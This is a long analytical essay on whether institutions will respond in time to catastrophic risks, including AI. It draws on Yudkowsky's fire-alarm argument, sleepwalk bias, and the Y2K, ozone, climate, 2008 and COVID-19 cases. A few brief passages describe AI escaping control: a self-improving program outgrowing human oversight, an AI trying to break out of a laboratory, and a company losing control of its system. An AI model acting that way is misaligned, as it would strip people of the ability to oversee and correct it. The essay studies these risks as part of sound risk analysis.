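To agree on when to act, people would need some signal that the time had come. Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such signal will arrive soon enough.

He begins with a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. If students in groups of three had each acted independently at that rate, someone would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did in only three of the eight groups. The other five didn't react even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the response rate fell to 10%. Students in groups seem to have judged whether this was an emergency by looking at the others,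 who looked calm because they were doing the same thing.

A fire alarm breaks this deadlock by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire. Yudkowsky expects the signs of approaching AGI to be like smoke, open to argument until somebody has built it.

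His main evidence is that people close to earlier inventions badly misjudged when they would arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one himself. Outsiders knew even less. Progress depends on what the leading team knows, so an average expert may have no idea how to do something just before someone else does it.

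Yudkowsky also doubts that experts who call AGI distant base the claim on a real model. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that it was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers whose forecasts depended heavily on the wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but the figure rose to 121 years when the question was about every occupation.

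These examples show that technology forecasts are poor, which is a good reason not to wait for certainty. They are weaker evidence that society won't respond, since people often prepare for events they can't date, such as floods.

An older scenario for how AI might arrive would give even less warning. A small group working in something like a basement builds a program that can improve itself, and it outgrows human control before anyone outside notices. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had earlier debated how suddenly such a takeoff could happen, with Hanson on the sceptical side. The fire alarm essay keeps a version of this scenario, giving a significant chance that there will be little visible sign "outside a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima".

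The idea that dangerous AI would be built in a basement now looks dated. Large companies build the most capable systems and sell them to the public, so AI is hard to miss. But people could still fail to notice how close the leading company is to a dangerous step, much as a physicist in 1942 could know a lot about uranium without knowing that a reactor was being built in a Chicago squash court.

The prediction that no milestone would settle the argument has held up fairly well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI has since done these things, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is imminent. The same page distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the International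 Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm if nearly everyone had agreed beforehand that human-level AI would soon follow.

But a response may not need anything like universal agreement. In the smoke-filled room, it was enough for one student to get up and report the smoke. A parliament can act with a majority, and a company with the approval of its board. Yudkowsky claims there will be no sign "that everyone knows and agrees on", but even if he is right, enough people in the right positions could become worried enough to act. How many people that takes depends on the measure. Funding alignment research needs only a few willing donors, whereas stopping a race between states needs most of the states involved.

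### Long neglect, then a lurch

Institutions can also act late and all at once. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner have argued that governments tend to ignore signs of a problem until the pressure passes a threshold, and then change course abruptly. Officials have limited time, so to take up a new problem they have to set aside one they are already working on.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a growing danger means that each year the country needs one more unit of safety measures than the year before. Each year's shortfall adds to public pressure, and the government does nothing until that pressure reaches 10.

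| Year | Measures needed | Measures in place | Shortfall | Accumulated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

In the fourth year the government finally passes a law. If it fits the law to the danger, it adopts four units at once, which is abrupt but the right amount. If it fits the law to the pressure, it adopts ten units when it needs four, and the country has too many rules for the next six years. A higher threshold lengthens the delay and increases the excess. At a threshold of 21, the government waits until the sixth year and then adopts 21 units when it needs six. The neglect and the overreaction have the same cause, since the pressure that drives the excess builds up during the delay.

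An observer in year three would see a growing danger and no response, and might cite this as proof of civilizational inadequacy. If she extended that trend, she would predict no response in year four either, which is the mistake Schubert describes. Years of inaction are therefore weak evidence about what an institution will do once it starts to respond, though they matter a great deal if the disaster comes in year three.

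Yudkowsky describes a real change of this kind. American opinion, he says, shifted gradually towards gay marriage while journalists kept treating support for it as a blunder by any national politician. Eventually someone tested that assumption and didn't suffer for it. Others followed, and within a few years the matter was mostly settled. He thinks something similar happened to public discussion of AGI in 2014, when the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that building it was "summoning the demon". Stephen Hawking had written a careful essay on the subject, which Yudkowsky thinks had much less effect. Both accounts are his interpretation, but they are hard to reconcile with any simple claim that institutions stay stuck.

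He doesn't expect a lurch to help much with AI. The fire alarm essay allows for a public panic, but predicts that it would have little to do with the real timing and would focus on fairly trivial dangers. He bases this on what he calls the law of continued failure. If a country protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords, he argues, it isn't competent enough to repair the system after thieves steal a hundred million passwords, because a country that could do that would already have chosen better ones. Nate Soares of MIRI later made a related argument about warning shots.

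This is too strong as a general law. A government may neglect a problem because nobody important was focused on it, and a disaster changes that. The law is more plausible where the failure came from a lack of skill, because a frightened legislature still won't quickly learn how to align an AI system.

### Could anything count against the view?

A theory that blames incentives when institutions fail and credits them when institutions succeed risks explaining every outcome. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns against finding inadequacy everywhere and gives an example of how to catch oneself doing it. He rejects the explanation that the babies died because parents don't really care about their newborns. If that were true, few parents would go to great lengths to save them, but some drove for hours every month to fetch the better formula from Boston. He also recommends betting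 money on such judgements. He once bet $25 that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, partly because he distrusted modern theoretical physics, and when they found it he concluded that he had underrated them.

The theory makes a testable prediction that easy improvements will go undone mainly where the people in charge gain little from them, can't recognise good advice, or can't act alone. Where none of these conditions holds, it predicts that someone will already have made the improvements.

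Hospital infections support the theory but fit poorly with the law of continued failure. Infections from tubes placed in large veins killed about 60,000 American patients a year. A five-item checklist, with instructions as simple as washing one's hands, cut these infections by half or more, yet many hospitals didn't enforce it. Yudkowsky used this for years as his standard example of inadequacy. When he looked again in 2015, hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions and infections had fallen by 43% nationwide. Carl Shulman pointed out that a new law had tied hospitals' federal payments to reducing these infections. Hospitals corrected a mistake they had made for years, probably in part because it had started to cost them money.

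One success story picked after the event proves little, just as a list of failed prophecies proves little about sleepwalk bias. Hindsight also makes improvements look easier and more obvious than they were. A reader of the book who knew military history remarked that the famous blunders in popular accounts often look much more reasonable after closer study.

A better test would begin with a hundred proposed improvements, chosen before anyone knew what became of them. One group of judges would rate how strongly incentives favoured each improvement, and another would check ten years later whether institutions had adopted it. If institutions had adopted 70% of the strongly favoured improvements and 20% of the rest, the result would support the theory. If they had adopted 45% of each, the theory would be wrong about the causes of failure, even though most of the improvements had not been adopted.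 If they had adopted 90% of each, institutions would be more adequate than Yudkowsky thinks.

For AI, the strongest evidence against the inadequacy view would be actions that require sacrifice, such as rival companies giving up large revenues for safety without pressure from law or public anger, or competing states agreeing on strict limits before any disaster and then keeping to them. A prompt law aimed at the right problem after a warning shot would also count against the view. Promises and summits are weaker evidence because they require little sacrifice, and an institution with poor incentives would readily offer them. Even the stronger evidence would not settle the risk of catastrophe by itself, since Rob Bensinger holds that the argument for that risk needs only weak claims about society, but each such observation should raise one's estimate of the chance of an adequate response.

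## What do past warnings of disaster show?

People on both sides of this argument cite past dangers such as the Y2K computer fault, the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change and the 2008 financial crisis. To use any of them as evidence, one has to know what forecasters predicted, whether they took people's response into account, what people did, and what would have happened without that response. What would have happened is always partly a guess, though a much better one for ozone than for Y2K.

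### The Y2K fault

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. In 1993 Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, gave a warning in the strict sense when he said that hardly anyone was working on the problem. The economist Edward Yardeni eventually estimated a 70% chance that the fault would cause a global recession. He knew that repairs were under way but expected them to fall short, so his figure was closer to an all-things-considered prediction.

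By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars on Y2K repairs. A few systems failed anyway. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But Y2K caused no general breakdown or recession.

Schubert counts Y2K among the disasters that people prevented, or probably prevented. Sceptics reply that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and fared about as well. If that is right, much of the money went to fixing a fault that would have done little harm.

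A calculation with invented figures shows why the sceptics rely on those countries. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the fault was dangerous and that it was harmless. Thorough repairs prevent chaos nine times in ten, so a country that made them has a 90% chance of a quiet New Year if the fault was dangerous, and a 100% chance if it was harmless. After a quiet New Year there, the chance that the fault was dangerous is

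0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%,

which is hardly different from the 50% she started with. Now suppose that a country with no repairs would have had only a 10% chance of a quiet New Year if the fault was dangerous. When that country also has a quiet New Year, the same formula gives 9%.

Defenders of the spending therefore argue that the low-spending countries were less exposed. Some of these countries relied less on old, custom-written programs. Those that started late could copy repairs that American and British engineers had worked out, and they bought corrected software from the same suppliers. If these advantages raised the chance of a quiet New Year from 10% to 60%, the answer rises from 9% to 38%. The argument fits Russia better than Italy or South Korea, which both used computers heavily.

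The evidence is thin, but it seems likely that big banks and insurers needed much of the Y2K repair work, and that the general collapse some people predicted would not have happened even without it. If so, Yardeni's figure was too high partly because he overestimated the fault, and partly because he underestimated the repairs. That would make Y2K weaker evidence for Schubert than its place on his list suggests.

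Y2K is not much evidence against Yudkowsky's theory either, because the theory predicts that people will fix problems like this one. A company that left its payroll program broken would suffer directly. It also knew the exact date of the problem and could make the repair without waiting for its competitors.

### The ozone layer with and without a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light. Forecasters estimated the damage that would follow if factories kept making the gases.

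The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve production of the main CFCs. They soon tightened it into a near-total ban.

*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) uses a computer model of the atmosphere to simulate a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals. In this "world avoided", production grows by 3% a year, or roughly tenfold in eighty years. Compared with 1980, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The losses over the poles last all year instead of one season. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics holds steady until about 2053, then falls almost to zero within five years. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning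 ultraviolet radiation in the northern mid-latitudes have more than doubled.

The tropical collapse is a problem for anyone who hopes to respond to damage as it appears, because measurements there would have shown little sign of it for decades. *It's official*, a blog post on the study, notes that the model did not include the effect of the extra CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, on sea temperatures, or the chemical effects of more ultraviolet light reaching the lower atmosphere.

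Ozone is much better evidence than Y2K because scientists can calculate what the gases would have done, though not how people would have responded. In the simulation, factories keep raising production into the 2060s even as sunburn gets steadily worse and most of the ozone disappears. Without a treaty in 1987, governments would probably have agreed on one later, or at least banned more products at home. The 67% figure is therefore a measure of the danger of unlimited production, and it overstates what the Montreal Protocol itself prevented. Delay could still have done serious harm, because the main CFCs stay in the air for decades. The same caution about overstatement applies to estimates of lives and health saved, such as the 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts that Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

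At least one expert underestimated the response. Richard Stolarski, an ozone scientist who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't thought the Montreal Protocol would work as well as it has, and that he had been naive about the politics. This is the mistake Schubert describes, though the example relies on one man's recollection.

Of the four cases, the treaty is also the strongest evidence against a sweeping version of the inadequacy view. Governments with conflicting interests restricted a profitable product before most people had suffered any visible harm. Incentives helped somewhat, though, because a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell substitutes.

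### How a worst case became business as usual

Climate forecasts show how a warning can unintentionally turn into a prediction. Around 2010, climate modellers adopted four standard scenarios to make their results comparable. The highest, RCP8.5, is named after the extra heating in 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. According to TABLE's summary *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, critics say it was meant to explore an unlikely future with no effort to limit emissions.

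RCP8.5 soon acquired another meaning, "business as usual". Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, notes that people often used this label and that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts focused on the scenario. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) found the label in both scientific and popular writing.

Labeling RCP8.5 "business as usual" can easily lead readers to make two mistakes. The first is to treat it as the typical future without climate policy, when such a future could take many forms and RCP8.5 is an extreme one that involves a dramatic expansion of coal. The second is to assume we are heading for a future without climate policy, when many governments already have policies.

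Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines would lead to better policy. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020), in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, defended RCP8.5, arguing that it matches past and expected emissions up to 2050 better than the other three scenarios do. Their original comparison used the International Energy Agency's projection for policies already in force. In that comparison, RCP8.5 overestimated total carbon dioxide emissions up to 2050 by about 235 billion tonnes, while RCP4.5, a much milder scenario, underestimated them by about 386 billion.

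RCP8.5 was the closer of the two scenarios, but the actual path was heading between them. Critics replied that newer scenarios with moderate emissions fit much better by the same test. A good match up to 2050 is also weak evidence about 2100, and RCP8.5 becomes most extreme in the second half of the century.

The climate scientist Michael Mann had a different worry. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), he connected the argument for a lower baseline, about 3°C of warming instead of 3–5°C, to a newspaper article that dismissed the need for rapid emissions cuts. People could use the lower figure as a reason to do less, whether or not it was more accurate. Schubert feared that optimistic forecasts would lead to this kind of complacency.

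### What people have done about the climate

When governments signed the Paris Agreement in 2015, the world was on course for about 4°C of warming, according to the newspaper Dawn. UNEP's annual estimates of warming under policies already in force have since fallen. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave 2.8°C, down from 3.1°C a year earlier.

The 2026 report, published on 21 October, still forecasts 2.8°C of warming by 2100. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. These are conditional forecasts, like the 40% and 4% in the flood example. Warming could exceed 2.8°C even if countries respond as assumed, because the figure means a 66% chance of staying below that level, according to the Chinese news agency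 Xinhua (2026).

The response to climate change has been large but not enough. Projected warming has fallen from 4°C to 2.8°C, which is 60% of the way to 2°C and 48% of the way to 1.5°C. This is only a rough measure, because UNEP has revised its data and some of the fall would have happened without climate policy. UNEP now says that countries can no longer keep to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to limit the overshoot as far as possible, and that their current pledges would deliver a cut of only 11–15%.

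Emissions are not yet clearly falling either. Their growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016.

A believer in civilizational inadequacy would have expected roughly this result from a danger whose harms fall mostly on other countries and later generations. Governments can also reverse their responses. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that the United States withdrew from the Paris Agreement, ended tax credits for wind and solar projects, and ordered coal plants to stay open longer than planned. The gap between countries' pledges and their policies appears to have narrowed this year, but the Mail & Guardian says this is largely because UNEP removed the American pledge from the calculation.

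The best evidence for Schubert's view comes from solar power, where forecasts of the response itself were much too low. Xinhua reports that between 2013 and 2025 the world added three times as much renewable electricity capacity, and seven times as much solar, as forecasters had expected in 2015. Coal and oil supply grew more slowly than projected, according to RTTNews' *Global Warming Will Breach 1.5°C, Requiring Deep, Fast Cuts, UN Reports* (2026).

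Still, it isn't clear how much of the error came from misjudging people's willingness to act. Solar panels became far cheaper than expected, and many buyers wanted cheap electricity more than they wanted to prevent a disaster. Solar is also the success people remember, while carbon capture, which many planners had high hopes for, has grown slowly.

UNEP also looked at 69 large cuts in emissions between 2000 and 2020 and found that 63 came within two years of new or stronger climate policies. That makes it more plausible that such policies reduce emissions, but a list of large cuts can't show how often governments pass a policy and no large cut follows.

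### A crash that officials did not expect

Before 2008, American lenders gave mortgages to many people who were unlikely to repay them, and banks sold bundles of these loans around the world. A few economists warned of the danger. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told a meeting of central bankers that new kinds of finance could make a catastrophic failure more likely, and he got a cold reception.

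Most people in authority were reassuring. Robert Lucas, a Nobel prizewinner, told fellow economists in 2003 that they had, for practical purposes, solved the problem of preventing depressions. Ben Bernanke, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in March 2007 that the damage from risky mortgages would probably stay contained. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and lending between banks froze.

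The crisis counts against Schubert only if people wrongly predicted that someone would act. Bernanke's statement doesn't quite fit, because he misjudged the danger rather than the response to it. Lucas's fits better, because he was confident that policy could prevent a depression, but he was at least half right. Central banks lent on an enormous scale after Lehman failed, and Congress approved a $700 billion rescue a few days after the House had voted down an earlier version. American unemployment peaked at 10%, compared with about 25% in 1933. Most economists think the slump would have been worse without the rescue, though nobody knows by how much.

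This pattern resembles the long neglect followed by abrupt change that Jones and Baumgartner describe. It also counts against Yudkowsky's law of continued failure. Some of the officials who had missed the danger then managed the emergency fairly well, though their skill was useful only because the first failure was survivable.

### The cases against the five conditions

The table compares the cases with Schubert's five conditions for sleepwalking. Some entries for climate change and 2008 are his own, and the rest are rough judgements.

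| | Y2K | Ozone | Climate | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Slow, with a fixed date | Slow | Slow | Slow build-up, then weeks |
| **Poor observability** | No | At first | No | Yes |
| **Low salience** | Only in the early years | No, people feared skin cancer | Yes | Yes, while house prices rose |
| **Conflict or free-riding** | Little | Some, but few producers | Severe | Severe, as lenders competed |
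| **Harder than first thought** | No | No, substitutes came quickly | Mixed | Yes, losses spread in unexpected ways |
| **Result** | Little harm | Near-total ban | 1.5°C limit lost, 4°C less likely | Severe crisis, then a large rescue |

People responded worse to the dangers that met more of the conditions. Schubert would expect this, but it shouldn't count as a successful test. Two of these cases are his own examples, and a list of conditions based partly on the financial crisis will naturally fit that crisis.

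The table also can't show whether his explanation is better than its rivals. Yudkowsky's account of incentives would put the cases in much the same order, and so would a much simpler theory that people solve problems when the solution is cheap. Four cases are too few to show which of the five conditions matter.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner (2013) compiled one of the few systematic collections of alleged false alarms. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases in which someone claimed that a government had regulated a health or environmental risk that turned out not to exist.

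Only four cases qualified as real false alarms, meaning that regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (roughly 67% or more) that the risk didn't exist.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 |
| Alarm with no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
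| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the American response to swine flu in 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a virus that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million of the country's 200 million people received the vaccine, some of them died from its side effects, and the epidemic never came. The officials had reason to fear an epidemic, since no new flu strain had previously appeared without causing a major one. But they never properly discussed a committee member's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer.

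Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and missed dangers much more common. The low number of false alarms is more striking because critics of regulation had put forward all the cases in the sample as false alarms. The list included ozone depletion and global warming, which are both in the "real risk" group.

The conclusion depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. False alarms would make up 4 of the 88 cases (about 5%) if all 32 risks turned out to be real or partly real, and 36 (41%) if they all turned out to be imaginary. The definition of a false alarm also excludes mistaken warnings that regulators ignored, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Anyone studying the accuracy of warnings would want to count that claim as a false alarm.

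Some of the "real" risks are also disputable. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier publication of the same review for treating uncertain risks as established. For example, he objected that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. He argued that such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might be why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner themselves accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

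The comparison with missed dangers is weaker still. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies, from 2001, contained only missed dangers, including some where people ignored even what the Agency called "loud and late" warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones. So the missed dangers and the unnecessary precautions don't come from the same set of cases, and the evidence doesn't show how common one is relative to the other.

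If Hansen and Tickner are even roughly right, many of the dangers that governments regulated were real, and people's efforts deserve more credit for the disasters that didn't happen than a sceptic who dismisses the dangers would give them. But Hansen and Tickner didn't record what anyone had predicted about those efforts, so their review can't show whether forecasters underestimated them, which is the question in the dispute over sleepwalking.

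### What can a few remembered cases support?

Schubert, his critics and Yudkowsky all chose their examples to illustrate a point. Famous examples aren't typical either, because a danger that engineers fix early and easily may never become well known.

Even a random sample of four cases would give only a very rough estimate of how often people respond adequately. If two of the four were successes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%. The estimate also depends on what counts as success. The response to climate change failed if the goal was to limit warming to 1.5°C, but it was at least a partial success if the goal was to avoid 4°C.

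No historical record can include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it, and a larger sample of past warnings doesn't fix this. Suppose a hundred civilizations each face ten dangers, and each danger has a 10% chance of killing everyone. About 35 of them survive all ten (0.9 to the tenth power is 0.35). Historians in those 35 would find that their ancestors had survived every danger, just as historians in a much safer world would. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own survival, but a perfect record is less reassuring when only survivors can read it. Near misses and large disasters that left survivors are better evidence, because people can record them whichever way they turn out.

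These problems mean we can't use the cases to estimate how often institutions fail, so the cases can't supply a prior. The problems matter less for claims about what is possible, since one well-documented example is enough to show that something can happen. Governments agreed to ban CFCs, a profitable product, before the worst harm arrived, so institutions don't always fail. Governments have also understood the danger of climate change for decades and spent heavily on it, yet still missed their own target of limiting warming to 1.5°C. That is a counterexample to Adams's law, which holds that people always avoid a slow disaster they can see.

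The cases also give forecasters a reason to include society's response explicitly. A forecast that assumes no response at all to a large, visible danger will usually be wrong, as RCP8.5 was for readers who took it literally. But the response may still be too small. The climate forecasters who were wrong by a factor of seven about solar power were still right to worry about the temperature.

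## What did the COVID-19 pandemic show?

Governments were slow to act on the first reports of Covid-19. Once people were visibly dying, governments closed much of the world economy within weeks, but afterwards they did little to prepare for the next pandemic. People who expect a strong response to AI risk tend to cite the closures, while those who expect a weak one tend to cite the slow start and the poor preparation since.

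### A slow start

The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Italy locked down on 9 March and Britain two weeks later. Britain's public inquiry concluded in November 2025 that the government had done "too little, too late". It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave, nearly half the total.

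The danger was visible well before that. On 27 February, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 19% chance that the virus would spread to billions of people, according to *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), a LessWrong post about the pandemic as practice for existential risks. Even experts who raised the alarm often did so quietly, apparently to avoid causing panic. They may have kept each other calm, like the students in the smoke-filled room.

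The post also attributes Britain's delay to behavioural scientists advising the government, who were nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown. Compliance was higher than expected. If that account is right, officials underestimated how people would respond, and their mistake made the government's response later and weaker. Schubert's sleepwalk bias can therefore be one cause of the failures that Yudkowsky describes.

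### A forecast that assumed nobody would react

On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London published its ninth report on the virus, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). Its worst-case projection was about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if there were no control measures and people did not change their behaviour, which the team called unlikely. This was a business-as-usual forecast, like the 40% forecast for the town without a levee.

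The team also forecast what would happen under different policies. Imperial College London's *COVID-19*, a news page on the report, lists five measures that the team modelled alone and in combination. They ranged from seven days at home for people with symptoms to a broad policy of cutting contacts outside the household, school or workplace by three-quarters. Under a milder package that slowed the epidemic without stopping it, the team still expected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and at least 1.1 million in the United States.

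About 350,000 Americans died of Covid-19 in 2020. The team gave the figure of 2.2 million as a warning, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show that the team expected people to sleepwalk. The British government says that the report informed policy in Britain and other countries, so the warning may have helped to prevent deaths on that scale. But anyone who read 2.2 million as a prediction would have been far too pessimistic about the first year.

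### Staying home without an order

American counties locked down at different times and some never did, so researchers can estimate how much people would have changed their behavior without lockdowns. Goolsbee and Syverson (*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, 2020) used mobile phone records to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million businesses from the start of March to mid-May, and found that visits fell by about 60%.

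Goolsbee and Syverson found that stay-at-home orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits to businesses. They compared neighbouring places in the same local economy. In the Quad Cities, for instance, Moline, Illinois, was under an order while Davenport, Iowa, was not. Businesses on both sides of such borders lost most of their customers. Simply comparing weeks with and without orders overstates their effect, attributing a drop of about half to them, because the virus both prompted the orders and frightened customers.

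Other details also suggest that fear drove most of the fall. Visits began dropping before most of the orders, fell further where more people had died, and shifted from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

The method counts only visits, not spending or infections. An order in Illinois may also have frightened people in Iowa, in which case the comparison misses part of the order's effect. Still, a forecaster who considered only what governments would order would have missed most of the early change in Americans' behaviour, which is good evidence that the bias Schubert describes is easy to fall into.

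People staying home during the pandemic is weaker evidence about how society will respond to AI risk, because staying home protects the person who does it. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his university's business school, that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and that they don't fully count the harm of infecting others. He therefore saw a sound economic case for restrictions beyond what people choose on their own. A reader of *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* feared that the strong reaction happened only because isolating protected the people who did it. Giving up chatbots doesn't make someone safer if a company loses control of its most powerful system, so nearly all of the useful response would have to come from companies and governments.

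### What did the pessimists get wrong?

*Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* collects predictions that proved too gloomy. On 19 March 2020, Robin Hanson doubted that most governments could contain the virus by copying a few surface features of China's policy, but Germany and New Zealand did roughly that within two months. Government modellers expected London to run out of intensive care beds, but it didn't. Tara Kirk Sell, a health security researcher, was surprised that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

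The post's explanation is that governments and individuals have a stronger short-term aversion to danger than many people suspected, though it fades when the threat is no longer imminent. The post calls this the "Morituri Nolumus Mori" effect, Latin for "we who are about to die don't want to". It also says that planning was as poor as the pessimists had expected.

Some predictions failed because they were wrong about the virus. On 1 March, Wei Dai predicted that half the world, about 3.9 billion people, would be infected and that 190–760 million would die, which implies a death rate of 5–20% among those infected. According to *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19*, nearly everyone has since caught the virus, so Dai underestimated its spread. His prediction was too high because he overestimated the death rate. Early data had suggested that 10–20% of infected people would need hospital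 treatment, while a later estimate for Britain in the comments on the post was 2.3%. Vaccines, which were part of the societal response, lowered the death rate further.

The list also leaves out optimists who were wrong. On 26 February, President Trump said that the fifteen American cases would soon be close to zero, and credited his government's good work. He predicted that the response would be enough when it wasn't, which is the opposite of the mistake Schubert describes.

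Schubert joined the discussion in June 2020, agreeing with the post and noting that he had called this mistake sleepwalk bias. He also cited the social theorist Jon Elster on "the younger sibling syndrome", the tendency to credit others with less capacity for reflection than we know we have. When asked whether the idea had led him to any predictions, Schubert quoted an economist friend who, on 9 March, had expected fairly low mortality in most rich countries, but only because of drastic measures. Those measures came, but mortality was not low in Britain, Italy or the United States. The same friend thought that economists often make the reverse error by modelling people as taking the future fully into account.

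The same amount of fear can be enough to contain one danger but not another. Epidemiologists write *R* for the average number of people each infected person infects, so an epidemic grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose frightened people cut their infectious contacts by two-thirds in each of three epidemics. If *R* starts at 3, close to early estimates for Covid-19, it falls to 1 and the number of new infections holds steady. If it starts at 1.5, it falls to 0.5 and the epidemic dies out. If it starts at 8, it only falls to about 2.7, and the virus still spreads rapidly.

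*R* stayed close to 1 in the United States for months. The post suggests that people relaxed when cases fell and took more care when they rose. This pattern keeps a danger at the level people will tolerate, which for Covid-19 meant a great many deaths. It also depends on people getting frequent news about how bad things are. Lockdowns in Europe did better, temporarily bringing *R* down to 0.6–0.8.

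The post imagines AI following a similar course over a couple of years. Warning signs grow a little every day, but most people ignore safety specialists' warnings. Governments and major news organisations say there is nothing to worry about, and people learn little from small disasters. Then attitudes change suddenly and governments ban or restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late. Another reader doubted that even a timely ban would last. Better algorithms would let developers do more with the computers they already had, so a last-minute ban might bring only a few years' delay.

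### Preparing for the next one

The pandemic had some useful results, especially the ability to design and make mRNA vaccines quickly. *Humanity Learned Almost Nothing From COVID-19* acknowledges this but argues that the world spent trillions on the crisis and learned very little for the next one. Many people instead concluded that vaccines don't work or that governments had orchestrated the pandemic.

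In the United States, $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was cut from President Biden's main spending bill before it passed, although smaller sums survived elsewhere. The threshold model of institutions, in which delay leads to an oversized response, fits the lockdowns much better than it fits this cut.

One explanation is that nobody was ready to use the opportunity. David Manheim blamed global health security organisations in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning* (Peter, 2025). He wrote that they were busy trying to stop the spread and only began to look past Covid-19 around mid-2021, largely because they lacked capacity. If he is right, people who want good AI policy after a disaster should write it beforehand, because those who understand the problem best will be busy with the emergency.

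### Soares's test

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI treated the pandemic's aftermath as a test of how governments respond to warning shots. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, to work on governments' handling of biological risks as practice for AI. His example was gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn how they might evolve. He argued that if the world could not agree to ban this research after a pandemic that killed tens of millions, it would not agree on the much harder problem of AI. By October 2022, he wrote, people had achieved "approximately nothing" despite valiant effort.

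Soares gave two main reasons why AI is harder. First, governments often fund biological laboratories themselves, and he thought the research had little support beyond a few scientists who found it interesting. Enormous commercial interests, by contrast, favour rushing ahead with AI. Second, the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is less clear and more abstract than the argument about viruses, and everyone already accepts that pandemics happen.

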